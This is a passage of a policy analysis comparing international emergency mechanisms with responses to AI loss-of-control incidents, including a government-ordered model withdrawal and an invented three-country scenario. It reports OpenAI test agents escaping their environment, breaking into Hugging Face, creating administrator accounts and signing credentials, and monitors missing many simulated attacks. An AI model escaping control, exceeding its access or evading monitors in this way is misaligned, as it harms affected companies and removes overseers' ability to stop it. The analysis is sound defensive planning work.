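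| Oil supply (International Energy Agency) | Loss of 7 per cent of supply, or agreement without a threshold | Secretariat makes a finding that members can vote down; in practice, members agree | Binding under the formal trigger, otherwise voluntary | Release on 17 January 1991, as the air war on Iraq began | National oil stocks | Supplies recover, or members have released what they promised |
| Challenge inspections (chemical weapons) | One member's request | Requesting state, unless three-quarters of the Council object | Binding | Never used | Inspectors | After 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |
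| UN Security Council | Threat to the peace, breach of the peace or aggression | Nine of fifteen members, with no veto | Binding | Demand for withdrawal on the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, August 1990 | Sanctions and force, through member states | Often no fixed end; a veto can block repeal |

The recorded times start from different points, so they are only roughly comparable. For example, the two days recorded for WHO in 2026 exclude the time Ebola spread undetected.

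In most of these arrangements, whoever can declare an emergency cannot order anyone to respond to it. The main exception is the Security Council, which can do both, though any permanent member can veto either step. Governments let WHO's Director-General declare an emergency on thin evidence, apparently because the declaration commits them to very little. They are much more reluctant to grant the power to order a response.

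The quickest responses came from authorities that needed no permission from abroad. The Fed could create dollars, and Japan could report on its own power plants. On 11 January 1991, the oil-consuming countries approved a plan to release stocks they already held, so they only had to activate it when the bombing began six days later. Even the Security Council's embargo on Iraq depended on each country's customs officers and banks.

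Governments also tend to avoid formal triggers that lead to drastic measures, such as compulsory oil sharing and challenge inspections. By contrast, WHO's Directors-General have declared international health emergencies nine times since 2009, probably because a declaration leads only to advice.

AI has no agreed trigger for an emergency response yet. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should set one off. If negotiators set a single numerical threshold that led straight to compulsory shutdowns, governments would probably find reasons not to use it.

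### Who can stop an AI system, and how fast

Switching off a hosted model is the simplest remedy, and the provider controls the switch. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic use it. The company had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and two days later Amazon told officials that its researchers had bypassed some of the model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. in Washington they gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and a related model, Mythos 5.

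They then issued a legal order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from both models. Anthropic complied by disabling the models for every customer. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, published the log of a script that had been sending Fable a short message every minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. The technical work may have taken much less time, because Anthropic's executives were still arguing with officials after they learned of the order.

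Whether there was an emergency remains disputed. Anthropic said that the method had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could find too. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had not taken the problem seriously. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and that customers began to get Fable back on 1 July. Withdrawing the model took hours but restoring it took almost three weeks, so anyone designing such a power should plan the restoration as carefully as the shutdown.

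The order cut off users everywhere, but only the US government could issue it, so another government that wanted an American model switched off would have had to ask it to act. Export controls are also poorly suited to this purpose because they govern who may receive a technology rather than whether it is safe. A bill in the House of Representatives, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give federal officials direct power to make companies disable models that could cause catastrophic harm.

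A provider cannot stop an incident it has not noticed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By OpenAI's account, they went from running code on one machine to administrator access on several groups of servers in under 13 hours. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the attack, and linked the activity to the attack the next day.

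OpenAI's staff then moved quickly, and in the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories the agents had used to exchange messages. But they did not find and shut down the last version from the same family of models until 29 July.

OpenAI has since set itself deadlines, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Staff must then pause the training run or test unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a reverse decision rule that operates in minutes, since staff must pause if they are still in doubt.

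The deadlines help only if monitoring detects the incident. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitors ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitors missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in every run.

Once an agent has moved to other companies' computers, cloud providers and data-centre operators have to cut off its computing power. They can suspend an account or disconnect a server within minutes if they know which one. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes shutdown inside data centres as fairly straightforward, but warns that finding the right machines could be very difficult or effectively impossible. It rates controls at data centres as technically ready and controls built into chips as far from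 ready. A 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, would make each chip stop working without a valid licence. The countries with access to the most advanced chips would have to agree to build this into every such chip.

Agents also need credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open accounts. Whoever issued a credential can cancel it almost at once. The software company MuleSoft sells a "kill switch" that blocks an agent's credentials, for a single request or for a whole company account. Hugging Face had already replaced two stolen credentials by the time OpenAI told it about them. Cancelling credentials doesn't stop an agent that can make new ones, as some of the agents inside OpenAI could after they obtained the key the system used to sign credentials.

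Network owners can isolate infected machines and block their outside connections. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that these steps can stop an agent from spreading even when defenders don't fully understand what triggered it, although a fast agent can spread before people can respond manually. Isolation is feasible for a company or a hospital, but much less so for the whole world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, concludes that an attempt to shut down the global internet would probably fail because the network has so many alternative routes, and that it would also disrupt essential services.

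Vermeer also considers exploding nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a pulse strong enough to do this over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake this for an attack and retaliate.

Patching repairs the weakness that an agent exploits. It is usually the slowest of these measures, because the software's maker has to write the patch and every owner has to install it. A patch may also fix only one of several weaknesses. OpenAI reported a flaw to the maker of one of its software tools on 6 July and blocked the affected routes, but two days later its agents were using another, previously unknown flaw in the same tool.

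None of these measures can recall an open-weight model. Each download is a complete copy that works without the developer, so no company can shut them all down. Hosting sites can stop offering the files, which prevents some new downloads, and cloud companies can refuse to run the model. Their refusal still matters for the largest models, which need more computing power than most people own, but a small model can run on a personal computer. Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely across such machines. Governments would have to rely mostly on protecting the targets by cancelling stolen credentials, isolating networks and patching software.

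### An invented scenario in three countries

In this invented scenario, a company in country A has developed a powerful model. An agent has copied the model's parameters and is using stolen accounts to rent servers from cloud companies in countries A, B and C. The agent is also disrupting hospital booking systems in C. One Monday at noon, a cloud company in B notices the pattern and counts 100 copies. Nobody knows whether a person or a government is directing them.

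If the number of copies doubles every d hours, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t hours. In 48 hours, it grows 4-fold if d is 24 and 256-fold if d is 6.

| Time since discovery | Real response that took about this long | Copies if the number doubles every 24 hours | Copies if it doubles every 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | OpenAI's limit for an alert and a pause | 103 | 112 |
| 4 hours 38 minutes | Withdrawal of Fable 5 after the order | 114 | 171 |
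| 24 hours | WHO's deadline for notification after an assessment | 200 | 1,600 |
| 48 hours | WHO's Ebola declaration in 2026 after laboratory confirmation | 400 | 25,600 |
| 11 days | Agreement on the 2026 oil release after war broke out | 204,800 | No realistic figure |

Real growth would slow as the agent ran out of servers it could use. But the formula also shows why two countries cannot easily solve the problem alone. Suppose countries A, B and C each have a third of the copies, and A and C remove all of theirs while B does nothing. The remaining third must triple to restore the old total, which takes about 1.6 doubling times. That is 38 hours at the slower rate and nine and a half hours at the faster one, unless A and C keep the agent out.

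B may well hesitate, because investigators may need days to work out who is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which officials and analysts in the United States advised a fictional president on a similar event. A cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later the players learned that AI agents were behind it and had spread worldwide. The players would have treated an attack by China as an act of war, but they wanted China's rapid cooperation against a rogue AI.

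The players also found steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. The governments of A, B and C could take such steps while their investigators were still working. We cannot tell from the exercises whether a foreign government would agree to this, because all the players represented the American side.

Rules like those of the nuclear conventions would help most in the first hours. B's government could reach officials in A and C at any time and send them the account names and network addresses that the cloud company had found, before anyone fully understood the attack. The three countries would also have already agreed on the terms for sending engineers to help. The nuclear duty to notify falls on the state where the accident happens, but in this incident that state could be the developer's country, the one with the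 servers or the one with the damage. A and C also could not force B to suspend the accounts.

The financial model would remove copies fastest if the right officials already knew one another. The officials with authority over cloud companies in the three countries could agree by telephone on what to look for, then have the accounts suspended at the same hour, each under their own law. They could draft the orders months ahead, as the Swiss regulator did for Credit Suisse. If they acted five hours after the discovery, they would face fewer than 180 copies even at the faster rate. The plan would fail if B were outside the group or its officials lacked the legal power. Officials could also underestimate the problem, as central banks did for more than a year before October 2008.

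Under the health model, an international body could take up the cloud company's report without waiting for B's government to notify it. It would still have to ask B for verification, and B would have 24 hours to reply. If the body's head declared an emergency after 48 hours, the agent would already have 400 copies at the slower rate. The declaration would still be useful, because it would give every country the same description of the agent and start any plans that companies had tied to it. At the faster rate, it would come too late to keep the number of copies small, and advice alone would not remove the 25,600 that existed by then. Some governments might also block all traffic from B's cloud companies, much as others closed their borders to Ugandan travellers in 2026.

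The formal timetable for sharing oil takes 23 days, and even at the slower rate the agent could double 23 times in that period. The oil system's advance stocks and reverse decision rule suit the scenario better. Cloud companies could prepare and test a way to suspend many accounts at once before any incident. The suspension could then stay in force unless governments voted it down, with a deadline of hours instead of days. An official would still have to certify that the agent had met the trigger. If there were 100 copies of the agent and their purpose was uncertain, that official might be as reluctant as the oil Secretariat was when Sweden asked for help in 1979.

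### Whether an international response would always be too slow

At the faster rate, the invented agent grows 16-fold on the first day, and international bodies seldom make a serious decision within a day. Software can spread much faster than this agent. In January 2003, the computer worm Slammer at first doubled about every eight and a half seconds and infected most of the world's vulnerable computers within ten minutes. Gruetzemacher (2026) accepts in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions.

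An agent that has to copy a large model to each new computer could not spread as fast as Slammer. Copying 500 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than an hour, and the new computer also needs enough suitable chips. The agent could spread faster by leaving the model with its provider and sending requests to it, but the provider could then stop every copy at once. The fastest agents may therefore be among the easiest to stop. This is only a rough rule, because connections between data centres are often much faster and a small model takes up far less space. A small open-weight model that spread across ordinary computers would be fast and very hard to stop.

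Governments can save the most time by deciding in advance how to respond to an emergency and letting whoever can switch the system off carry out that decision. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic "circuit breakers" for accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, like those that halt share trading when prices plunge or shut down a reactor that exceeds its safety limits. Companies and governments could introduce them now with fairly little political difficulty. If a circuit breaker fails, the system it protects should disconnect by default.

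Automatic measures are less suitable against an AI system that is actively resisting, since it can adapt to them. In that case, Gruetzemacher prefers deliberate steps, each needing approval at a higher level than the last. They run from closer monitoring, through cutting networks and computing power, to shutting down electricity supplies. Gruetzemacher builds here on the classification proposed in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). He would almost never automate the electricity shutdown, because a false alarm could deprive billions of people of water, food or medical care.

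Advance authorisation therefore works best for narrow measures that are easy to reverse, such as suspending a set of cloud accounts for a day. A national law might let a cybersecurity agency do this as soon as two other countries had confirmed the same agent. The international agreement would consist mainly of a shared list of signs, contact points that are always open and a promise to act on a confirmed report. The agreement would matter most to a country like B in the scenario, whose officials might otherwise spend the first day looking for a legal basis for acting.

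This approach also seems compatible with how China prepares for disasters. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that AI companies' safety policies, with their tests and tiers of measures planned in advance, closely match the preparatory phases of China's emergency system. But Chinese officials would have to go far beyond such preparation to suspend accounts on the word of two foreign governments. The American side doesn't seem ready either, judging by the day of telephone calls that preceded the Fable order.

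Some of the time pressure may be avoidable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that most losses of control will be gradual. The attack on Hugging Face partly fits this, because the 13-hour break-in followed two months of warnings. On 8 May, OpenAI's agents first tried to get round their restrictions, and by 26 May an internal team had seen them exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, after another alert, the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI now concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. An international system for sharing reports of near misses might have taught the staff what such signals meant, but OpenAI would have been unlikely to report events that it did not yet consider important.

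International bodies that need days to decide would be more useful after the first shutdown. An agent could leave dormant copies on personal devices and restart them when governments relax their measures, so Gruetzemacher wants the threat eliminated before anyone reconnects the affected systems. In the scenario, A and C would need evidence that B had cleaned its servers, and B would want the same from them. Inspectors and expert committees could take a week to check this without much harm, as long as the affected systems stayed disconnected. If the three countries reconnected too early, one surviving copy would become 256 in two days if the number of copies doubled every six hours.
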